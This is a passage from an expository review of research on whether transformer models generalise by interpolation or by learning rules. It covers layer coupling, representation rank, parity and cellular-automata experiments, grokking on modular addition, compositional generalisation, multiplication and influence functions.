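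Layers were clearly coupled in trained models but not in models with random weights. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling grew throughout training and became strongest between adjacent layers. Comparing Jacobians across tokens also showed that different tokens' effects on their own updates were strongly coupled, while the coupling of one token's effects on others varied from pair to pair.

Aubry and colleagues then averaged the last token's coupling over all pairs of layers for each model, using prompts from six benchmarks. They compared this average with the model's score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on the same benchmarks. A linear fit to average coupling explained 80% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.8). The scores were more closely related to coupling than to parameter count, number of layers or representation length.

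They found an even closer relationship, with an R² of 0.93, in three vision transformers that they trained to classify small images. But the points in that comparison were checkpoints from just three training runs. Accuracy rises during training, so anything else that rises during training will correlate with it.

### Straighter paths and exponential growth

Training also changes the shape of a token's path. Aubry and colleagues rescaled every update to length 1, then divided the path's length by the straight-line distance between its ends, which gives 1 for a straight path. This ratio averaged 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in models with random weights. In a 32-layer model, a ratio of 4.25 means the path ends 7.5 from where it started. That distance would be 32 if the path were straight and 5.7 if all the steps were perpendicular to each other, so the trained paths are still far from straight.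 But Sarfati and colleagues saw nearly straight paths in GPT-2 Medium with random weights, so the effect of training may depend on the model or the measure.

In most trained models, the representation's length also grew exponentially, by a similar percentage at each layer. At 5% per layer, for example, a vector becomes 4.8 times as long after 32 layers. In models with random weights, each layer instead moved the representation about the same distance.

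Aubry and colleagues suggest that coupling could cause both changes. Suppose every layer multiplies a representation's first coordinate by 1.1 and its second by 1.02. After 30 layers, a token that started at (1, 1) is at (17.4, 1.8). Its length has grown almost exponentially, and its path has straightened as it turned towards the first axis.

This explanation treats each update as the Jacobian multiplied by the representation. But in a model with normalisation, making a representation slightly longer hardly changes the update, so this product is usually close to zero and the equation would predict almost no movement. The measured straightening and growth are still real, but coupling may not cause them.

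### Other explanations for the correlation

A leaderboard score is an imperfect measure of generalisation. The questions are public, so some may be in a model's training data, and many test facts that a model could have memorised. The vision experiment used held-out images, which test generalisation more directly, but only to images of the same kind.

The quality and amount of training could also explain the correlation. Coupling grows during training, so it may partly reflect how thoroughly a model was trained. Among models with about seven billion parameters, scores range from 39 for Pythia 6.9B to 68 for Qwen2 7B. OLMo 7B scores 43, and OLMo 1.7, a later version of the same size, scores 53. Parameter count is therefore a weak baseline for predicting scores in this collection.

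Models from the same family also have similar patterns of coupling. In Llama models it is highest in the middle layers, while in Gemma models it starts high and falls in later layers. Differences between families can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose three models in one family have couplings of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 and scores of 36, 35 and 34, and three in another have 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 and scores of 66, 65 and 64. Higher coupling goes with a lower score within each family, but a line fitted to all six models slopes upward, with an R² of 0.90.

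The reported p-value, the probability of a correlation this strong arising by chance, is about one in a billion. The calculation assumes that the models are independent, but related models are not independent. That p-value and an R² of 0.8 together imply a sample of about 25 models, so the comparison may leave out some of the 30 or more in the study.

Because Aubry and colleagues fitted their line to all the models, the R² doesn't measure how well coupling predicts the score of an unseen model. To test that, they could leave out every Qwen model, fit the line to the rest and predict the Qwen scores. Coupling would be useful if it predicted those scores better than simpler information, such as the number of training tokens or the loss on held-out text. High coupling alone doesn't guarantee good answers, since a network that repeats one random linear layer has perfect coupling.

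### Rank during pretraining and fine-tuning

Comparing checkpoints of the same model avoids differences between model families. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo 2 and Pythia models. It computes the effective rank of the last token's final-layer representations across 15,000 web texts, using the share of variance along each perpendicular direction. For example, shares of 90% and 10% give an effective rank of 1.4.

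During pretraining, the loss fell almost steadily, while the rank dropped sharply at the start, grew to two or three times its size and then shrank again. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved both while the rank was growing and while it was shrinking again. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce a fact without being given options, most of the improvement came while the rank was shrinking.

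These phases don't necessarily reflect a change in how a model reasons. The researchers reproduced all three in a tiny linear classifier, which had to meet only two conditions: some classes were more common than others, and the representations had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Language models meet both, with tokens as the classes.

When developers trained a Llama 3.1 8B model to follow instructions, the rank rose during supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) and preference training (learning from pairs of better and worse answers). It fell during reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could check.

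Li and colleagues also fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on a dataset of conversations from Anthropic. The later the checkpoint, the lower its loss after fine-tuning on held-out conversations from that dataset, but the higher its loss on AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions. The later checkpoints also had a higher rank, but because they had trained for longer too, we can't tell whether the higher rank caused the worse results on AlpacaFarm.

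Reinforcement learning had a different drawback. On a set of competition maths problems, the trained model solved more problems than the original when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. To illustrate, suppose one model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. It solves 28% of the problems within 16 attempts and 99% within 256. A second model is more reliable but can solve fewer kinds of problem. It always solves the same 60% of problems and never the others, so it scores 60% with either number of attempts.

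A higher rank therefore isn't always better or worse. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, but in one experiment they changed the representations directly. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variance cut Pythia 1B's accuracy on SciQ from 84% to 23%, about the level of guessing. Removing the top directions instead had little effect, so much of the information the model needed was in directions with little variance.

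### Inferring a hidden reversal

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested whether changing the geometry changes a model's behaviour. Their task uses four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq". Each word has a correct response, either "left" or "right", which earns $25 or $5. Every 15 to 32 trials, all four correct responses reverse without warning. A model that has learned that the responses reverse together can get the other three words right after seeing one change, whereas a model that learns each word separately has to relearn all four.

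The researchers ran 30 sessions on each of 11 Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The prompt contained all the earlier words, correct responses and rewards. A session counted as showing inference if the model was right significantly more than half the time on the first different word after a reversal. The models showed inference in 16.2% of sessions, and larger models did so more often. Human sessions showed inference more often than the models' sessions, but the researchers had excluded human sessions with less than 80% accuracy.

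Zeng and Wang use "context" to mean the set of responses that currently applies. They checked whether the models represented the context in the same way for different words, using two measures. The first is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to identify the context on some words and tested on others. The second, the parallelism score, is the average cosine similarity between the directions in which different words' representations move when the context changes.

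For example, suppose "baf" moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1) when the context changes, and "teq" moves from (3, 0) to (3, 1). Both move in the same direction, so the parallelism score is 1. A classifier trained on "baf" that checks whether the second coordinate is above 0.5 also works for "teq". If "teq" moved from (3, 1) to (3, 0) instead, the score would be -1 and the classifier would be wrong about "teq" in both contexts.

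The classifier's average accuracy was 85% in sessions with inference and 75% in sessions without it. The parallelism score was 0.50 with inference and 0.41 without. The difference was clearest in the upper layers. But sessions with inference came more often from larger models, so some of the difference may be due to model size. Even in sessions without inference, a similar classifier identified the context with about 90% accuracy before the next word appeared, so a model can represent the context in a reusable way and still fail to use it.

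The researchers then changed the models in two ways:

| | Sessions with inference | Accuracy on the first different word |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 16.2% | 45% |
| Trained only to make the directions parallel | 43.2% | 63% |
| Trained to predict responses and rewards in other sessions | 76.1% | 77% |

Training on other sessions also raised the parallelism score from 0.48 to 0.64, although the objective had no geometric term. When the researchers applied the geometric objective only to the lower layers, accuracy on the first different word rose by about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Applying it to the middle layers raised accuracy by 17 points, and applying it to the upper layers raised it by 21.

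This is good evidence that changing the geometry can change behaviour, since the geometric objective never rewarded the model for predicting a response. But the objective used the true context, response and reward of every trial as labels. To give "left" and "right" consistent directions, a model has to represent the correct response before it answers. The models may therefore have learned the task from the labels, whether or not parallel directions were useful. A control could use the same labels to separate the contexts without making the directions parallel.

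### The same pattern in different words

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of a pattern that don't depend on the words in it. They wrote sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which both follow the pattern ABBA but use vocabularies with no words in common. They tested three Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

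The study compared the vocabularies using centred kernel alignment, which is high when the items close together in one set match those close together in the other. Alignment was highest in the middle layers, but the measurement mixed patterns of three and four words, so some of the alignment could reflect pattern length.

A second test used only four-word patterns. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third. The researchers trained a linear classifier on one vocabulary to identify the pattern from a layer's update, then tested it on the other vocabulary. It worked best in the middle layers, where a similar classifier was less accurate at identifying the last visible word.

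There were six possible patterns, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. But the last three words alone narrow the choice to two, so a classifier could reach 50% without any information from the complete examples. ABB, for instance, could continue as ABBA or ABBB. The last word was difficult to identify, but it could still have been in the residual stream, since the classifier saw only what each layer added.

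Zhang and colleagues also reported that intrinsic dimension fell in the middle layers, where many earlier studies found a peak. They measured it on a different task, using tokens the model generated while solving maths problems, so the choice of points may explain the difference.

The researchers then removed attention heads from Gemma 3 12B and measured its accuracy on school maths problems. Removing the heads that seemed to combine information lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. But this doesn't test the shared pattern representations, because they didn't change those representations or measure how well the altered model completed patterns such as ABBA.

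### Training with geometric objectives

If a particular geometry helps models in general, training a model to have it should improve results on a wide range of tasks. *GeoLAN* (Pan and Woodard, 2026) added two geometric objectives to next-token training. The first spreads representations evenly over all directions. It scales them to length 1, picks random directions, and penalises the squared difference between the variance along each direction and 1/d, where d is the number of entries in a representation. In two dimensions, the target is 0.5 along both axes, but representations that all lie along the first axis might have a variance of 1 along that axis and 0 along the other. The second objective discourages attention heads from using only a few independent patterns.

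Pan and Woodard fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and three Gemma 3 models on web text, with four random seeds for each version. They compared GeoLAN with ordinary fine-tuning and with a version that used weight decay. The table gives the percentage-point differences in accuracy on 2,000 exam questions from MMLU.

| Model | GeoLAN minus ordinary fine-tuning | GeoLAN minus weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | +0.40 | +0.55 |
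| Gemma 3 4B | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | -0.40 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | -0.45 | -0.80 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. GeoLAN also didn't consistently make the models' answers more stable when questions were reworded. On about 800 questions, the 4B Gemma model gave roughly four more stable answers with GeoLAN than with ordinary fine-tuning, while the 12B model gave about five fewer.

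The geometry hardly changed. In Llama 3 8B, where Pan and Woodard report the clearest improvement, the share of variance in the ten leading directions was 0.6 percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning (p = 0.027). Their main text gives 0.027 as the p-value for the comparison with weight decay, but their detailed results give 0.22 for that comparison.

The objective for spreading out representations may have been too weak. Llama 3 8B's representations have 4,096 entries each, so even if all the representations lay along a single line, the average penalty would be about 2/4096², or one ten-millionth, and GeoLAN multiplies this by 0.001. A single attention head that always attends to the same token would add about 0.24 to the loss. If GeoLAN's code follows the published formulas, nearly all the geometric penalty comes from the attention objective.

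GeoLAN therefore neither shows nor rules out that geometry causes better generalisation. An even spread may also be the wrong target, since Pythia's accuracy on TriviaQA improved most while variance was becoming concentrated in fewer directions.

### Interpolation or rules?

None of these results is evidence for interpolation over rule learning, because coupling describes how layers respond to small changes. A model could have coupled layers whether it interpolates or learns rules.

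Li and colleagues compared Pythia with a system that looks up its training data. The system finds the longest stretch of text at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the training data, then predicts the token that followed it there. Pythia's probabilities became more like this system's while the rank was growing. The similarity then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy on TriviaQA rose. Closer matching of exact word sequences therefore can't explain the later improvement. But a system that looked up passages with similar meanings could also improve, and trivia questions mostly test recall of stored facts rather than the application of a rule.

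In the reversal task, copying a word's most recent answer fails immediately after a reversal. But each session has 10 to 16 blocks of trials, so after the first two blocks the prompt usually contains both answers for every word. A model could find an earlier block in which "baf" had the same answer as now and copy the answer "teq" had in that block. Scoring only the first reversal would prevent this. It would be a fair test for the models trained on other sessions, because they could have learned from those sessions that all four answers change together.

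Zhang and colleagues' study uses two vocabularies, so shared words can't explain its results, but similarity in the middle layers still could. In those layers, "cat dog dog cat" may be close to other ABBA sequences from training. A model would give the same answer whether it applied a rule or copied the position of the repeated word from those neighbours.

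## Can a transformer be right where interpolation must be wrong?

To rule out similarity as the explanation for a right answer, researchers need a test case whose most similar training examples all have a different answer. Gray built such a test from parity, which is 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number.

### Why similarity fails on parity

There are eight lists of three digits. Suppose the training examples include all of them except 111, whose parity is 1.

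| Digits that differ from 111 | Lists | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| One | 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
| Two | 100, 010, 001 | 1 |
| Three | 000 | 0 |

Let w_1, w_2 and w_3 be the weights that a similarity-based predictor gives to lists at these three distances. The total weight for 0, minus the total weight for 1, is

lead for 0 = 3w_1 - 3w_2 + w_3

If the weights fall with distance, w_1 is greater than w_2, so the lead is positive and the prediction is wrong. For example, if each weight is e to the power of minus the number of differing digits, the predictor gives 111 only a 26% chance of having parity 1. Equal weights also give the wrong prediction, because four of the seven lists have parity 0.

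The same happens whichever list is missing, since changing one digit always reverses the parity. For lists of n digits, if the weights are r^d at distance d, with r between 0 and 1, the wrong answer outweighs the right one by 1 - (1 - r)^n, which is positive. Gray also proves that kernel ridge regression and Gaussian processes, which can give examples negative weights, get the missing list wrong with a Gaussian kernel. Decision trees fail too, because a tree groups lists by fixing some of their digits. Any group with a free digit has equal numbers of each parity, so leaving out one list puts its parity in the minority.

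All of this depends on how similarity is defined. The proof covers similarity measured on the raw digits or on the embeddings that enter the transformer. At fixed positions, changing any one digit moves the embedded list by the same distance, whatever embeddings the model has learned. The proof doesn't cover representations after attention has mixed the positions.

### Learning a rule entry from its consequences

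Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict successive rows of cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. Each row had 101 cells. Each cell is 0 or 1, and in Rule 150 its new value is the parity of itself and its two neighbours. These three cells can form eight patterns. The training loss left out every prediction for one of them, so the model never received the right answer for that pattern.

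A wrong answer still has consequences in later rows. Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, and all the cells outside this short stretch are 0:

| Row | If 111 gives 1 (correct) | If 111 gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| Next | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 |
| After that | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 |

The mistake changes one cell in the next row and three cells in the row after it. The correct values of those three cells follow from the patterns 101, 010 and 101, which aren't hidden, so all three errors add to the training loss.

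To use this signal, Gray had the models predict four rows in succession, feeding the predicted probabilities for each row back in as the input for the next. Training could then correct an early prediction based on the errors it caused in later rows.

| Rule and training | Patterns hidden | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 150, 50 passes through the data | 1 of 8 | 8 of 80 |
| Rule 150, 220 passes, only patterns that had failed in every run | 1 of 8 | 47 of 60 |
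| Rule D, four rows | 8 of 32 | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D, four rows, predictions rounded to 0 or 1 | 8 of 32 | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D, one row | 8 of 32 | 0 of 10 |

For Rule 150, a run counts as successful if the model got at least 70% of the hidden cases right. In all eight early successes, the hidden pattern was 010 or 101. With longer training, every run succeeded for four of the other six patterns, but only 4 of 10 runs succeeded for 111 and 3 of 10 for 000. Accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near zero until the model got about 85% of the visible cases right, then rose sharply. Before that point, the later rows probably contained too many other errors for those from the hidden pattern to stand out.

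Rule D uses five cells and isn't pure parity, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply to it. Models trained on one row scored 63.1%, close to the 62.5% they would get by always giving the most common hidden answer. Models trained on four rows averaged 96.7%. Accuracy was still 99.8% with 14 of the 32 patterns hidden, but with 16 hidden it fell to 55.3% and no run succeeded. The visible patterns have to provide enough evidence about the hidden ones.

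### Where the answer appears in the model

Gray examined two Rule 150 models that got every hidden case right. Linear classifiers and the logit lens both showed parity appearing only after the last layer.

| Stage | Classifier for left neighbour | Classifier for parity | Logit lens, hidden pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 52% | 52% | 1–3% |
| After first layer | 75% | 57% | 0% |
| After second layer | 77% | 98% | 100% |

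Removing the first layer cut accuracy on the hidden pattern to between 13% and 21%, and removing the second cut it to zero. This suggests that the first layer gathers information from the neighbouring cells and the second computes the answer. In one model, a neuron in the second layer averaged 1.00 when the parity was 1 and 0.00 when it was 0.

Gray also fitted a polynomial to the model's outputs and took its large interaction terms as confirmation that the model computes XOR, which here means parity. This adds little, because the polynomial has eight coefficients and can fit any outputs for the eight patterns exactly. If the model's answers are right, the polynomial must have a large term for all three cells together.

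A further proof shows that a single transformer layer can compute any rule of this kind. Attention copies in the two neighbours, and the MLP block has one neuron for each pattern. If 0 is coded as -1, the neuron for 111 can compute ReLU(x + y + z - 2), which is 1 for 111 and 0 for every other pattern. But eight such neurons form a lookup table, so a model could fill in the missing entry correctly without learning that all eight entries follow one rule. The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned this.

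### Solving for the answer

One objection is that the later rows imply the missing answer, so the model solves for it rather than inventing it. Gray's own analysis supports this. A solver that used only one predicted row could not identify the hidden values. With two rows, it had about 31 equations for an average of 12.5 unknown cells and always found every hidden value.

The objection is right about invention, but solving for an answer is still different from averaging similar ones. Given the same starting rows and visible answers, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, got less than 1% of the hidden cases right. However, the forest predicted each cell separately, so it couldn't try out a hidden answer and check the consequences. The comparison therefore shows that similarity wasn't enough, but it doesn't show that the task needs a transformer.

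The solver's result also makes the failed runs harder to explain, because only one answer fits the data. Gray reports that for two patterns, some models settled on a consistent alternative rule. One possible explanation is that a model marks a hidden cell with an unusual probability, such as 0.3, and learns to treat that value as 1 in the next step. It would then predict the later rows correctly but give the wrong answer for the hidden cell.

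When nothing in training implies the missing answer, transformers usually get parity wrong. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, coded the digits 0 and 1 as 1 and -1, so that the parity of two digits is their product, xy. They left out every example where both were -1. On the remaining examples, xy always equals

x + y - 1

but for the missing case this gives -3 instead of 1. Their transformers learned a function very close to this sum, even though the product fits the training data equally well. The researchers prove that some simpler models prefer the fit of lowest degree, meaning the one that multiplies the fewest digits together.

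*Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, August 2026) reports the same failure in a standard transformer, which got 100% of the seen cases and 0% of the unseen ones right in all five runs. When the researchers added a learnable mask to the attention scores, initially set to favour interaction between the two relevant digits, accuracy on the unseen cases rose to 100%. But they designed the mask using their knowledge of the task, so the model didn't have to learn which digits mattered.

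A transformer can sometimes find the right rule without such help. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a task on lists of 20 digits, where the answer is 1 only if every digit is 1. In training, half of the lists were all ones and half had a single 0 among the first 15 digits. In the test lists, the 0 was among the last five digits, which had always been 1 in training. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data doesn't depend on those five digits, so it gives the wrong answer. Averaging the training answers by similarity also fails, because each test list differs from the all-ones examples by one digit and from the other examples by two. The trained transformer still got every test case right.

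No later row revealed the answer here. The transformer probably succeeded because it can apply the same search for a 0 at every position, which makes a rule that covers all 20 digits simpler for it than one that ignores five. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) also found that transformers may not learn the lowest-degree fit when the inputs are ordinary integers. How a transformer handles missing cases therefore depends on which rules its architecture and training favour.

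### Choosing the space afterwards

Defenders of interpolation have a stronger reply to the parity experiment. Gray tested simple predictors on both the raw digits and the model's representations, using six runs in which the transformer got over 95% of the hidden cases right.

| Space | Nearest neighbours | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Three raw digits | 0% | 0% |
| Embeddings of the three cells | 0% | 0% |
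| Final representation of one cell | 0–100% | 94–100% |
| Final representations of the three cells | 72–100% | 95–100% |

After the layers have changed the token representations, similarity between the new representations often gives the right answer. The transformer's last step may therefore be interpolation in a better space, but calling it that doesn't explain how the model built the space.

For example, we can add a fourth coordinate to the raw digits, equal to ten times the parity. The list 111 becomes (1, 1, 1, 10), 100 becomes (1, 0, 0, 10) and 110 becomes (1, 1, 0, 0). 111 is then 1.4 units from 100 and 10.0 units from 110, so its nearest neighbours all have the right answer, but only because we already solved the problem when we calculated the fourth coordinate.

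Any function, even a table of random answers, can be described as interpolation if someone may choose the space after seeing the answers. Interpolation then predicts nothing, because it is compatible with every possible result. For it to make predictions, the space, or a procedure for finding it, has to come from the training data alone.

The nearest-neighbour results based on one cell's final representation also varied from 0% to 100% between successful models. A model's answer can depend on one direction even if distances depend mostly on other directions, so similarity in the final space does not always describe even the last step well.

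### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, is another case where the original space is misleading. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Suppose a predictor treats each number as a separate token and counts two sums as similar if they share a number in the same place. Changing only one number always changes the answer, so a sum's nearest neighbours all have different answers from its own.

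With p numbers and one missing sum, the right answer has p - 1 training examples, none of which shares a number with the missing sum. Each wrong answer has p examples, two of which share a number with the missing sum. If examples that share a number have weight w_1 and the rest have weight w_2, the total weight for each wrong answer exceeds the total for the right one by 2w_1 - w_2. This difference is positive whenever closer examples get more weight.

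In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer solves this task for 113 numbers. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorised them, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

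The model's embeddings place each number at an angle on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The attention and MLP blocks then add the angles of a and b. If these angles are s and t, the blocks use identities such as

cos(s + t) = cos s cos t - sin s sin t

The logit for each possible answer c is approximately a weighted sum of

cos(w_k(a + b - c))

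over the frequencies. Every term is 1 when c is the right answer. On the 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 are at 270 and 150 degrees, which add up to 420 degrees, the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores -1.

Using several frequencies separates the right answer from wrong answers that score almost as high at one of them. The model mainly used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, where the right answer scores 1, but -0.99 at frequency 35. With equal weights, its total over all five frequencies is 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

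Removing the five frequencies reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. This is stronger evidence than finding a circle in the representations, because it shows that the model's answers depend on those frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also found that the circuit grew gradually while test accuracy was still low. Accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a later theory treats memorisation and the circuit as competing solutions that differ in efficiency under weight decay, and it correctly predicted that a model could also lose its ability to generalise.

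Networks trained on modular addition do not all learn the same circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that different training settings can lead to different mechanisms, and that one network can contain two. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains that in two-layer networks without attention, the random starting weights determine which frequencies the neurons use.

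A circle is a smooth curve, so someone could still call this interpolation along a manifold. Parity works the same way if each 1 is a half turn, because 111 makes one and a half turns and ends up where 100 does. In both tasks, examples with the same answer end up close together, but that is because the model has added the angles.

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, show that an explicit similarity method can learn such a space too. They started with an ordinary kernel machine. On sums modulo 61, it fitted the training examples perfectly but got almost none of the held-out ones right. They then repeated three steps:

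1. Fit the kernel machine to the training examples.
2. Find the input directions that affect its predictions most, by averaging JJ^T over the training examples, where J is the Jacobian with one row for each input coordinate.
3. Use the result to rescale the inputs, so that these directions count more in the similarity.

The held-out accuracy hardly changed in the first eight rounds, then rose sharply to 100%. The training error was zero throughout, so only the change of space can explain the improvement. The learned matrix compares numbers by their difference around the circle. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with features like these can carry out the same Fourier algorithm. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) concludes that grokking on modular arithmetic does not require a neural network or gradient descent.

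This version of interpolation chooses its space using only training data, before seeing the test answers. It also shows that a method can both use a kernel and learn an algorithm. Gray's proof rules out predictors with a fixed measure of similarity, but not every method that learns one.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Gray's other experiment tested whether a transformer could combine two operations that it had never seen together. The model received five numbers from 0 to 63. It had to work out which two operations turn the first three numbers into the fourth, then apply them again with the fifth number in place of the third. For example, suppose the input is 6, 3, 4, 5 and 8. XOR and OR, which work on binary digits, fit the first four numbers because 6 XOR 3 = 5 and 5 OR 4 = 5. The model should therefore write 6 XOR 3 = 5, then 5 OR 8 = 13.

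Seven operations gave 49 ordered pairs, and training left out one pair at a time. On average, the model got 42% of the left-out cases right, compared with 4% for kernel ridge regression, the best similarity-based method tested. In four pairs that Gray studied closely, removing the written intermediate steps lowered the model's accuracy from 28–73% to 6–33%.

Each operation had appeared in training with other partners, so this tests recombination, not discovery of a new operation. A simple search that learned a table for each operation from the training examples and tried every pair did much better than the transformer, scoring over 99% in all seven cases reported.

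Other controlled tests have found that models rely more on familiar patterns. *Faith and Fate* (2023) compared the steps needed for test problems with those in the training data. The partial computations needed for a problem had usually appeared more often in training when the model answered correctly than when it didn't. The paper describes the models as matching pieces of familiar calculations instead of learning the underlying procedure.

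Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching exactly. Suppose the word pairs "red cup" and "blue hat" lead to the same answer whenever the same third word follows them. If training also includes "red cup lamp", a learner can substitute one pair for the other and infer the answer for "blue hat lamp". The coverage of the training data is the set of inputs that a learner can reach through such substitutions.

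In their experiments, GPT-2 models learned covered cases faster when more shared contexts supported the substitution. Pairs that led to the same intermediate result formed clusters in the models' representations, so inputs that behaved alike were close together even when they had no words in common. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about 2%, which is chance with 50 possible answers. But the researchers had filled in the underlying tables at random, so no method could have inferred the missing entries. In Gray's experiment, by contrast, later rows determined the answer.

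Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of a real failure in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on sequences of operations and tested them on new sequences of the same operations. When the operations were six random one-to-one tables, models trained only on final answers scored 0%, even on sequences of two operations. Models trained to write every intermediate result did almost perfectly. The answers could in principle be worked out from the training data, which included every table in other sequences.

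Models trained on the final answers of string operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only vowels, sometimes appeared to generalise. But different sequences of operations can have the same effect. For instance, finding the most common letter and then sorting gives the same result as just finding the most common letter. Accuracy was 70% when every test sequence had at least a weak equivalent in training, and 4% when none did. Writing out the steps didn't fully solve the problem, since models that did so also did worse when operations appeared in unfamiliar positions.

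Changing the training examples can remove some failures of this kind. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) used artificial versions of facts such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". Its eight-layer model learned to combine facts that had each appeared in other combinations, but scored close to zero on facts it had seen only on their own. The model seemed to find Michelle in its lower layers and look up her birth year in the upper ones, and the isolated facts had never appeared in the position this later lookup used.

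The researchers repeated every fact with a placeholder before it, which moved the fact into that position. The model then combined the isolated facts correctly, though it had never seen any of them combined in training. This worked only if the other facts also appeared in the new format and the training data still included some combinations. The architecture could apply a learned procedure to new facts, but ordinary training had stored those facts where the procedure couldn't use them.

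### Multiplication and longer inputs

Transformers fail at multiplication for a related reason. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model to multiply four-digit numbers. It got less than 1% of the answers right, and a 12-layer model did no better. The models learned the digits at the ends of the answer but never the four in the middle. A middle digit can depend on four products of digits, plus whatever is carried over from the digits to its right.

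The same two-layer design reached 100% when training began with written intermediate steps and gradually removed them. The successful model stored products of digits at earlier positions and retrieved them later. In its final representations, the even digits formed one pentagon and the odd digits formed another parallel to it, which is another arrangement based on circles. Training the model to predict a running sum also worked, without any written steps. So the original model was large enough for the task, but ordinary training hadn't produced the solution.

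*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes transformers' difficulty with multiplication to the layout of the problem. In long multiplication on paper, each step needs only two digits and a carry, all close together, but writing the problem as a single line of tokens separates them. The paper also notes that standard transformers have almost no success on numbers longer than those in training.

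Abbe and colleagues explain why training on easy cases of parity may not transfer to harder ones. Suppose three digits are coded as 1 and -1, and the training lists contain at most one -1. The formula x + y + z - 2 gives the right parity for every training list, but it gives -3 instead of 1 when two digits are -1. In general, if the training lists contain at most r digits equal to -1, some formula of degree r or less fits them all. A model that prefers this formula will fail on lists with more than r.

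Results on longer inputs vary greatly from task to task. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* links success to whether a short program can solve the task using operations that resemble a transformer's. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) notes, for example, that transformers can copy longer strings if no token repeats but fail if some do. One plausible explanation is that the model finds the current token in the original string and copies the token after it. In "A B A C", that method doesn't determine whether B or C should follow A.

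Better results are possible when the architecture suits the task. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) designed a modified transformer with 280 learnable parameters to evaluate expressions built from "and", "or" and "not". Each pass through the model simplifies one level of the expression. After training on expressions with one or two levels, it could evaluate expressions of any length without error. The researchers supplied the level-by-level procedure, so the model only had to learn the operations. A very deep expression as a whole may look nothing like any training example, but each step in simplifying it resembles a step from training.

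## What do large language models show about interpolation?

The experiments with parity and modular addition worked because the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained. Nobody can check the trillions of tokens used to train a large language model so thoroughly, and a question that looks new may have appeared among them in different words. Researchers therefore try to estimate which documents a model's answer depends on, and test models on altered versions of familiar problems. In 2026, AI solutions to open mathematical problems provided another kind of evidence.

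### Estimating the influence of a document

The most direct way to measure a training document's effect on a model's answer is to remove the document, retrain the model and see how the answer changes, but this would take a full training run for every document. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate this change from the trained model, without retraining. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the method fast enough for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

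Let f be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer, and let L be the model's loss on one training document. The document's influence on the answer is

influence = -∇f^T H^(-1) ∇L

∇f and ∇L are the gradients of f and L with respect to the weights. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Giving the document slightly more importance in training would push the weights in the direction -∇L. Multiplying by the inverse of H weakens this push in directions where the average loss rises steeply, and multiplying by ∇f then gives the resulting change in f. Dividing the influence by N, the number of training documents, estimates the effect of adding another copy of the document. The estimated effect of removing the document has the same size and the opposite sign.

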